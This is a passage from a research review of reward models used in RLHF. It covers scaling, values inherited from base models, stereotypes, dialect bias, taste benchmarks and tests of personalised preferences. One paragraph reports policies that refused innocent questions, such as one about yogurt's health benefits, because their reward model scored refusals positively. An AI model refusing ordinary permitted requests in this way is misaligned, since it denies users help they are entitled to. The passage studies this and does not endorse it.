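| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 79.9 | 57.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84.1 | 67.8 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 95.0 | 86.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 78.0 | 54.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 85.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 |

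Larger models resist polished wrong answers better, at least up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the improvement again comes from recognising right answers. By the same rough calculation as before, the value of polish falls only from about 1.0 to 0.8 between the smallest and largest Llama models, while the score gap between right and wrong answers more than doubles.

Size does not make up for poor data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 54.0% on Hard and Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 56.1%, both below the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model. On reWordBench, Wu and colleagues found similar losses in small and large models. Given these results, developers have no good reason to assume that scale alone will remove the shortcuts that Verhoeven and colleagues found, though those specific shortcuts may not carry over to the largest reward models.

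## Whose values a reward model reflects

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a better job in another city or stay near an ageing parent. One response stresses the career and another the family. Both are accurate, harmless and equally well written, so tests of correctness, safety and bias can't establish which should rank higher. A reward model will still score one higher, and a policy trained on its scores will give that advice more often.

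### Three meanings of "human values"

Researchers use the phrase "human values" for at least three things that a reward model might capture:

- Majority votes: the response that most annotators choose.
- Group views: the answers that members of a particular group, such as Catholics or people over 65, would give.
- Considered moral judgement: what people would conclude after hearing the arguments and thinking them over.

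The preferences of most annotators, of annotators with relevant experience, and of people who have discussed the question at length can all differ. Suppose annotators compare two responses to a user who is choosing between a career and caring for a parent. Overall, 60% choose the response that favours the career, but 70% of those who have cared for a parent choose the one that favours family. After a long discussion, most people might reject both and want a response that first asks what the parent would like.

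Preference data measure majority votes only among the people the developer recruited. They can measure the views of different groups if the dataset records who made each choice, but developers usually pool the comparisons, which creates the problems with disagreement that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed. The data mostly miss considered judgement because a label records a quick choice without the reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to preferences in general.

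*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with human preferences. It proposes that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Someone would still have to judge which responses meet the standards, so a reward model trained on those judgements would face the same generalisation problems.

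Reward models learn some widely shared norms. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave five leading reward models a situation, a person's intention and two possible courses of action, one of which broke a social norm. The prompt didn't mention the norm, yet the models scored the acceptable action higher in 88% to 95% of cases. But each case had only one accepted answer, so the results are weak evidence of how reward models handle questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

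Many such questions hardly come up in preference data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF with the main value each expressed. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, compared with 3% for justice and human or animal rights. The entries included both chosen and rejected responses, so the figures show how often values come up, not which ones annotators favoured. About 200 entries on justice and rights give a reward model little to learn from, so the weight it gives these values may depend largely on its base model.

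### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured this dependence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026). They used exhaustive token search, a method some of them had introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). The reward model receives a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in the vocabulary as the response, so the search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

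A 2025 study compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens.

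In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 prompt variations to see whether the pattern held beyond a couple of prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too much computation, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary contains agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family").

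One study tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. We would expect this reversal if the scores reflect what the words mean as answers, and not just how common or familiar they are.

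The two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43), so the families overlap considerably. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Both families had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

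The second dictionary covers five moral concerns, and the results were clear only for care. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral view.

The difference between the families begins before preference training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B themselves assign to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern, including the reversal on negative prompts.

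They also calculated which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The formula behind DPO gives an answer: the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token. But this ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is 0.48. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a hundred million, the logarithm is almost six times as large, but the score is practically zero.

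For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so a larger base model is unlikely to remove it.

### How much preference data reduces the difference

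Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, kept the data and settings identical, and ran the full token search every 1,000 steps.

During training on a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed until about a third of the way through and then stayed roughly constant. By the end, the Gemma-based model had raised agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model had raised communion words such as "families", but the gap remained.

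The researchers then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The difference shrank as the data grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Two other results suggest that this many pairs is not always enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 pairs. Another team's published Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

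All of these models were trained on far fewer preference pairs than the 26 million used for Skywork-Reward-V2, so training on that much data might remove the difference. The content of the pairs probably matters too, since a model can learn little about freedom or family from comparisons of Python programs.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, which has its own biases. It doesn't correct the biases a reward model inherits from its base model, and the reward model can add these to the policy.

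### Opinions and stereotypes

Group views are easier to study with surveys because pollsters record who gave each answer. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score every answer option for 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle converted the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

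The comparison gives an alignment score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a question has four ordered options, from "very good" to "very bad". If the reward model gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a group's answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the alignment is still 0.67, even though the model and the group lean in opposite directions.

The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, the dataset of conversations that Verhoeven and colleagues also used, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the rankings of groups by alignment were broadly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views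 less well. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Telling a model which group to answer for had very little effect.

The measure may explain some of this agreement. A reward model that scores all the options about equally gets a nearly flat distribution, which is close to the answers of a divided group and far from those of a group that mostly agrees. A group could therefore rank high because its members disagree with one another rather than because the reward model shares their views. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may differ.

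Stereotypes raise a related question, which is how a reward model treats statements about a group. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used short contexts with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the stereotype higher in 51% of pairs, which looks neutral. But the average hides opposite tendencies:

| Type of stereotype | Share of pairs in which the stereotype scored higher |
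|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider sample, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven leaned each way. Models with higher scores on the first RewardBench were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but this link disappeared in comparisons between models from the same base-model family. This is consistent with reward models inheriting values from their base models, but it isn't proof, because models from the same family also tend to be of similar age and may share training data.

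### Dialect

A reward model can also serve a group badly by misjudging the way its members write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 non-programming items from the first RewardBench, mostly written in what they call White Mainstream English, and translated the prompts and responses into African American Language with a program. The program applied ten grammatical rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, then changed some spellings to reflect pronunciation.

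All 17 reward models were less accurate on the items translated into African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above a response that gave a number, but it reversed the ranking when the prompt and responses were in African American Language.

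The reward models also scored responses in mainstream English higher than the same responses in African American Language, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

The results on text written by people are less clear. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of passages, mostly tweets with mainstream equivalents written by people. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These passages had no prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so they are a weak test. But given the contrast with the results on machine-translated text, the models may have been reacting partly to unnatural translation. Speakers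 had rated the translated spellings as only moderately natural, and Wu and colleagues found that typos and other harmless changes also lower accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is the stronger evidence of unfair treatment, because the correct ranking shouldn't depend on dialect. Whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect is a separate question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that scores replies in standard English higher may therefore match what some of these users want.

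### When only taste remains

Most preference data mix taste with correctness, so a reward model can be fairly accurate without having learned anything about taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to separate the two. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs, covering fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and other writing.

Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style, where 3 meant good enough to publish. The benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

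| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four scalar models that Ying and colleagues tested averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. Two of them, a maths model and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Without those two results, the average is 54.7%, still close to guessing.

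*Beyond Correctness* contrasts the average score of scalar reward models with the 81.8% of the best generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and suggests that judging taste may require reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. The 81.8% comes from one model in one language, and the three generative models average about 65% across both languages. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with explicit reasoning did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so much better.

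The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a model that favours long answers could have scored higher for that reason. Some of the large score differences between genres also rest on very few pairs. For example, scores on Chinese poetry include 18.2% and 81.8%, which match two and nine correct answers out of 11.

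Even so, the low scores are striking because the benchmark leaves out pairs that annotators rated similarly. They gave the chosen English texts an average of 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, yet most reward models could barely distinguish them. However, only four annotators judged the English texts, all using the same definition of creativity. The benchmark therefore measures the shared taste of a small trained panel, and a reward model could score poorly on it while matching the taste of ordinary readers.

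### Do one-word answers and survey items matter?

Chatbots rarely answer in one word, and users rarely ask them to choose an option in an opinion poll. Reward models learn from full responses, so their score for the single word "Freedom" may be a poor predictor of how they would score a page of advice.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez show how much the form of a test can affect its results. They asked reward models to compare morally acceptable and unacceptable actions in short descriptions of everyday behaviour. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored the acceptable action higher only 39.4% of the time when the prompt was a fixed, general question, but 99.6% of the time when the prompt gave explicit instructions. The lower figure measured the model's response to an odd task rather than its grasp of morality. Elle checked whether the format of the survey questions affected the results, but on only one question.

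Christian and colleagues offer three replies. First, their main result held across 54 prompts. Second, an automated search in the 2025 study for high-scoring answers of several lengths, including two and nine tokens, found the same kinds of preference. These two replies make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one prompt or of single tokens, although nine tokens is still much shorter than a typical response. Third, they predict that a policy would learn to produce the top-scoring tokens, which differ between the two families, but they did not train a policy on the scores.

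Values can also affect the scores of full responses. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *EVALUESTEER* that reward models given no information about the user lean towards secular values and favour wordy, confident answers. This supports the general claim, but not the specific difference between Llama and Gemma.

The evidence that policies pick up such leanings from the reward model is mixed. Liu and colleagues edited a reward model to reduce its biases and found that policies trained on it became less wordy and less sycophantic, but they did not test moral or political values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, generally set those values, and later preference training rarely changed them. If that holds for RLHF with a separate reward model, the reward model's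 values may affect the policy less than its stylistic biases do. But when the researchers used artificial data designed to vary the values, different training algorithms produced different results from the same preferences.

A small preference in the reward model could still matter when two responses are otherwise equally good. With β at 0.1, scoring the career response just 0.2 above the family one would multiply its odds by about 7. A direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting model, using Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same data, and compare the policies' advice.

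## Testing on preferences the model was not trained for

A reward model's preference for long responses or secular values would do less harm if its rankings changed when a user wanted something else. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* follows common practice and defines generalisation as accuracy on preference pairs that were not in the training data. This doesn't test whether the rankings would change, because new pairs can reflect the same preferences as the training pairs.

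Tests of new preferences differ in whether and how the reward model receives the preference. The user may state it in the prompt, or the developer may supply a profile of the user. In other tests, the preference appears only in the labels of another dataset, so the reward model gets no information about it.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

RMGAP, which Zhou and Li released in May 2026, has 1,097 tasks: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in maths and coding, and 222 labelled as safety. The safety tasks test style on sensitive topics rather than safety, because they contain only harmless requests that sound alarming, and the researchers removed any task in which a response was a refusal.

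The researchers built each task in four steps:

1. A program chooses four writing styles. A style has a level from 1 to 5 on each of RMGAP's five dimensions, such as formality and conciseness. The distance between two styles is the sum of the differences in level, and any two styles in a task should be at least 8 apart out of a possible 20.
2. Language models from a pool of seven write a response in each style, keeping the essential content the same.
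3. For each response, a language model that can see all four writes a prompt describing a situation in which only that response fits. Its instructions forbid labels such as "formal" or "concise".
4. A language model paraphrases each prompt twice, which makes 12 prompts for the four responses.

Two AI reviewers then graded the responses and prompts, and GPT-5.1 settled disagreements. Programs checked the maths and code, and Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the data by hand.

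The "armed robbery" task has these four responses and prompts:

| Style of the response | Situation in the prompt written for it |
|---|---|
| Highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective, loosely structured | The user is preparing documents for a criminal case and needs a precise definition |
| Casual, verbose, lay, highly subjective, rigorously structured | The user has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop |
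| Informal, medium length, lay, subjective, fragmented | The user wants the basics for someone who has never heard of it |
| Highly formal, verbose, lay, balanced, rigorously structured | The user wants a detailed legal analysis, including why sentences are severe |

For the criminal-case prompt, the reward model should score the first response above each of the others. That gives three pairwise comparisons, and the model passes the best-of-four test only if it gets all three right. For the workshop prompt, the model should score the second response above those same alternatives.

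Each response is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and always ranks the fourth response first, then the second, the third and the first. It gets three comparisons right on the fourth prompt, two on the second, one on the third and none on the first. It therefore scores 50% on the 12 comparisons and ranks the right response first for 25% of the prompts. Any other fixed ranking gets the same two scores, so a general preference for long or formal answers can't raise a model's score, a protection few other benchmarks have.

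Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations, including these:

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B (generative, listwise) | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (generative, listwise) | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (generative, probability of "YES") | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

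A listwise judge reads all four responses and writes out a ranking. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt lead to the same full ranking.

The best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, is less impressive than it looks. Each pair of responses has two prompts written for it, and the correct ranking reverses between them. A model scores 100% on the two comparisons if it reverses its ranking correctly, 50% if it keeps the same favourite, and 0% if it reverses the wrong way. An average of 70% therefore means that correct reversals exceed wrong ones by 40 percentage points. If wrong reversals are rare, the best model adapted to the prompt in about 40% of cases and kept the same favourite in most of the rest.

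A model that ignored the prompt would be 100% consistent, so high consistency doesn't show that a model adapts. The two implicit reward models were 56% and 59% consistent, about the same as the best scalar model, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%. One of them, a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO, had a pairwise accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 62.7% for a scalar model built on the same base.

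Zhou and Li attribute the poor consistency of listwise judges to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orderings. They also shuffled the responses before each judgement, which may have contributed because the judge could see a new order as well as a new wording. The measure is strict too, because swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure.

The generative judges were also at a disadvantage because their instructions covered relevance, factuality and helpfulness but not style, although all four responses were supposed to be relevant and accurate. When judges graded each response separately from 1 to 10, ties counted as errors, which is probably why Llama 3.1 8B scored only 30% on pairs, well below what a fixed ranking would achieve. Better instructions and finer grades might improve these results considerably.

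RMGAP may mostly measure instruction following. The prompts were not supposed to name a style, but those about armed robbery ask for a "precise, objective definition" or "no legal jargon". A reward model can match such phrases to the responses, and its training data may well have covered this skill. Nobody checked whether the 24 configurations had already learned from similar requests. The low scores are therefore more informative than high ones would have been. If a reward model often fails to adapt to a preference stated in the prompt, there is little reason to expect it to adapt to one it must infer.

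The synthetic text also causes some errors. In the armed robbery task, the second and fourth styles are only 6 apart, which breaks the benchmark's rule. The fourth response is supposed to use lay language but describes "unlawfully depriving another person of their property". The workshop prompt asks about the consequences of the crime. The fourth response mentions long prison sentences, but the casual response doesn't mention any consequences, so a reward model that preferred the fourth response for the workshop might be reacting to this difference in content. Across the benchmark, "terse" responses average 528 tokens, almost half as many as "verbose" ones. Zhou and Li acknowledge that prompts and responses written by people might lead to different rankings.

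### Preferences given in a user profile

Most of a profile is irrelevant to any one request, so the reward model has to identify the relevant part. EVALUESTEER, the benchmark from Ghate and colleagues, tests this with simulated users whose values come from real people. The researchers selected 18 people with varied combinations of values from about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, authority and national pride. They then rewrote each person's answers as about 200 plain statements.

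They then combined each set of values with 16 style profiles. A style profile specifies whether the user likes responses to be verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. This produced 288 simulated users.

To create the preference pairs, Ghate and colleagues matched 24 survey questions to prompts that people wrote for the PRISM dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite answers to the survey question, then rewrote them in different styles. In some pairs the replies differ in values, and the right choice is the one closer to the user's survey answer. In others the replies share a position and differ only in style.

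The best of the six models tested improved from 42% accuracy with no information about the user to about 75% with the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. Irrelevant detail therefore appears to lower accuracy by about 25 points, but the researchers partly built this gap into the benchmark by keeping only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given the relevant statements alone. A fairer estimate would compare the same model's accuracy with short and long profiles on items not selected this way. Still, the items are clearly solvable, and the models often failed to use a relevant fact in the profile.

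That fact usually comes very close to giving the answer, because the profile includes the user's reply to the survey question on which the two responses are based. In one example, the profile states that God is not important in the user's life, and the responses concern religious belief. GPT-4.1 Mini picked the response that affirmed faith when it answered immediately, but it picked the correct one when it reasoned first. When the task depended on values, reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 Mini by 5 to 6 points and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by 2 to 4 points, but it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

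EVALUESTEER therefore tests whether a model can find a stated preference in a long text. To test generalisation to a new value, the researchers would have to delete the user's answer about God and see whether the model could predict it from the other answers.

Ghate and colleagues also had models choose between a response that matched the user's values but not their preferred style and one that did the reverse. Without instructions about which mattered more, the six models chose the response with the matching style about two times out of three on average, 33 percentage points more often than the one with the matching values. The preference for style remained when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the long list of values doesn't explain it. Style may be easier to recognise because almost every sentence of a response reveals it.

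*Personalized RewardBench* takes real people's questions and histories from LaMP-QA, a question-answering dataset that lists about five things each person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these things and one that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark has 2,830 such pairs, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each person's profile consists of up to ten of their most relevant earlier questions, with the background they gave.

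The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% on the three subjects. In this main comparison, the researchers did not give the reward models the profile, because standard reward models have not learned to use one. The scores therefore show how often a person's needs match what makes a good answer in general, not how well a reward model adapts to the person.

The two responses also differ in general quality. Human annotators gave the chosen responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. The gap is much larger for meeting the personal criteria (about 4.9 against 1.5), but a reward model could often choose correctly without any information about the user.

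Some of the right answers can also be predicted from style. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right response up to 65% of the time, about as often as some of the reward models. Unlike the reward models, though, it had been trained on pairs from the benchmark. Paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six scalar models by at most 2.1 points, so they probably weren't relying on the exact wording.

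The more relevant experiment compares ways of supplying the profile. The reward model was less accurate with the raw history in its input than with no profile. The researchers trained a separate language model, the "planner", to turn the history into a short list of likely criteria. With this list, accuracy returned to the no-profile level and often exceeded it. Gemini 3 Flash reached 97.8% to 99.1% accuracy when given the person's true criteria, though a high score was likely because it had also written the responses from those criteria. The contrast still suggests that inferring what a person wants from their past questions is much harder than applying a clear list.

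Training with profiles improved 12 of 15 results for reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, across five training methods and three subjects. The effect was mixed for models based on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. For example, the standard Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on lifestyle questions fell from 71.2% to 68.6%.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a control that would make such results easier to interpret. The paper represents each user by a direction in the reward model's internal features, which works like the set of attribute weights in the earlier weighted-sum model. It scores a user's held-out pairs with that user's own direction, then with that of another user chosen at random. If the two are equally accurate, the model has learned general preferences but nothing specific to that user. An equivalent check for EVALUESTEER and Personalized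 RewardBench would be to give the reward model the wrong person's profile.

### Preferences found only in another dataset

Cross-dataset tests give the reward model no description of the new preference. Lin and colleagues used them to show that implicit reward models are less accurate than explicit ones on unfamiliar data, by 3% on average and 7% at most. They trained each model on one of three datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Arena), then tested it on the other two and on Nectar, WebGPT and a collection of summaries.

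Switching datasets changes several things at once. Human annotators labelled HH-RLHF and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, and probably in how many labels are wrong. If a reward model scores 75% on its own dataset and 65% on another, the drop could come from a new preference or from more labelling mistakes in the second dataset. Comparing two reward models on the same test data largely avoids this problem, so the gap between explicit and implicit models is more reliable than any figure for how much accuracy either type loses on a new dataset.

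More controlled tests change only one thing, usually something other than the preference. In the response-shift test by Lin and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 labelled the new responses by the same procedure as the original ones. The standard for a good answer stayed the same, so the test measures how well reward models handle unfamiliar text. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* had already found in 2023 that reward models are more sensitive to new responses than to new prompts.

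*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) investigates why some datasets transfer better than others. The researchers kept the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and trained only a final scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested the four resulting reward models on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended partly on the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. It also depended on what they call connectivity, or how well the training comparisons cover the kinds of comparison in the test. Connectivity is close to the overlap condition, and a developer could use it to estimate before deployment whether a dataset covers the intended use.

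The same word can also refer to different preferences in two datasets. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained on HH-RLHF's prompts with most of the weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, but a second harmlessness reward model, not used in training, gave them negative scores. This conflict did not arise on BeaverTails, whose prompts are harmful.

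The two reward models had learned different standards of harmlessness, so if a researcher had tested the first against the second's judgements, the result would have looked like a failure to generalise. A cross-dataset score is hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the labels mean the same thing in both datasets.

### Whether the model represents the attribute

When a reward model ranks two responses wrongly, it may have failed to detect an attribute, or detected it and given it the wrong weight. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to separate these cases in *Probing Preference Representations* by looking inside the model. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

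They freeze the reward model and take its internal representation of each prompt and response, which it normally converts into a score. They then use a method called probing, which trains a simple linear classifier to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless, from this representation. Each classifier is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested on about 1,000 new ones. If it does well, the representation must contain information about the attribute.

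The easy version has two labels per attribute. These are the results for GPM-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average among the main models listed, beside the share of the commoner label in the classifier's training data:

| Attribute | Share of the commoner label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 60% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 68% | 69.9% |
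| Verbosity | 75% | 82.2% |
| Complexity | 87% | 91.1% |

The high score for complexity is weak evidence, because a classifier that called every response simple would be right 87% of the time if the test had the same mix of labels. The test may be even more lopsided, because five of the sixteen models listed score exactly 90.9%, which would be a strange coincidence unless their classifiers were giving every response the same label. Of the six results, only harmlessness is clearly far above what such a classifier would achieve.

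The hard version divides each attribute into three levels. GPM-Llama-3.1-8B still scored 87.3% on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness, where none of the other main models did better. Huo and colleagues found that no reward model ranked near the top on all six attributes.

They later added probes for fairness and ethics, using labels from GPT-4o. The best model, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 82.3% on fairness and 76.3% on ethics, while the more common label made up 52% of the training data for fairness and 58% for ethics. These results suggest that reward models represent attributes beyond the usual ones, but the probes may have relied on harmfulness, because the responses came from the dataset used for harmlessness, where unfair or unethical responses are probably often harmful too. Testing on responses that are unfair but otherwise harmless would show whether they did.

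Even a convincing probe can't show that the reward model uses an attribute correctly. The probe learns from thousands of labels for the attribute, while the reward model's preference data may never have shown whether the attribute is good or bad, as in the earlier example of invented sources. Probing can therefore rule out that a wrong ranking occurred because the reward model doesn't represent the attribute, but testing how much weight the model gives the attribute requires a separate experiment.

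### What a strict test would need

A strict test of generalisation to a new preference would train a reward model on pairs of responses that don't differ in one labelled attribute. If the attribute is whether a response cites its sources, then in each training pair either both responses cite sources or neither does. The preference data still include citations, but no direct evidence of whether people like them. Researchers have to train their own model for this test, since outsiders can rarely confirm that a published model's data meet this condition. The base model's training data will still include a lot of text about citations, so the test should also include a reward model made by prompting the base model without any preference training.

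In the test pairs, citations must vary independently of everything else. Responses with sources should be long as often as short, and right as often as wrong. Otherwise a model that has learned to score formal writing highly could appear to reward citations merely because formal answers tend to include them.

Real users, including some who want citations and some who don't, should then choose between the responses. The reward model also needs some information about each user to predict their choices, which could be a sentence stating their preference or five of their earlier choices. The researcher should report results for these versions separately, since using a stated preference and inferring one from choices are different skills.

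The resulting accuracy needs to be compared with several others. Suppose the reward model scores 50% without information about the user and 62% with it, and a second model, trained on data in which citations varied, scores 74%. The first model has achieved half of the possible gain. If it still scores 62% when given another user's information, none of that gain came from information specific to the user.

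People are inconsistent, so the highest possible score is below 100%. If users who see the same pair twice make the same choice 80% of the time, and their lapses are random and equally common on every pair, each choice matches their lasting preference about 89% of the time, which is the highest score a reward model could be expected to reach.

The existing tests each meet only part of this standard:

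| Test | Attribute withheld from training | Attribute varied independently | Real users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP | Not controlled | Partly | No |
| EVALUESTEER | Not controlled | Mostly | No, but real survey answers |
| Personalized RewardBench | Not controlled | Partly | No, but real questions and histories |
| Cross-dataset tests | Not controlled | No | In some datasets |

No published study appears to meet all three conditions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* comes close in some respects, with the control that swaps users and a synthetic experiment with a known true reward direction for each user. But it tests new pairs from users whose other choices it has fitted, and it does not withhold a labelled attribute. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar withheld combinations of objective and prompt type in their HH-RLHF experiment, but their models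 had trained on both objectives.

A researcher could base such a test on RMGAP's materials by training a reward model on pairs of equally formal responses that differ on the other four dimensions, then testing it on pairs that differ only in formality. Repeating this with each dimension in turn would show whether success on one dimension was a fluke. The prompts would need to come from people with real uses for the answers, and those people would have to choose between the responses.

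## Whether test scores predict the model that RLHF produces

Training a policy with every candidate reward model would show which one works best, but it would take far too much compute. Developers therefore choose by test score and hope that a higher score leads to a better policy. The main reason to doubt this is overoptimisation. Training would find responses that the reward model overrates, and a test with a fixed set of responses may contain few of them.

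### How true quality rises and then falls

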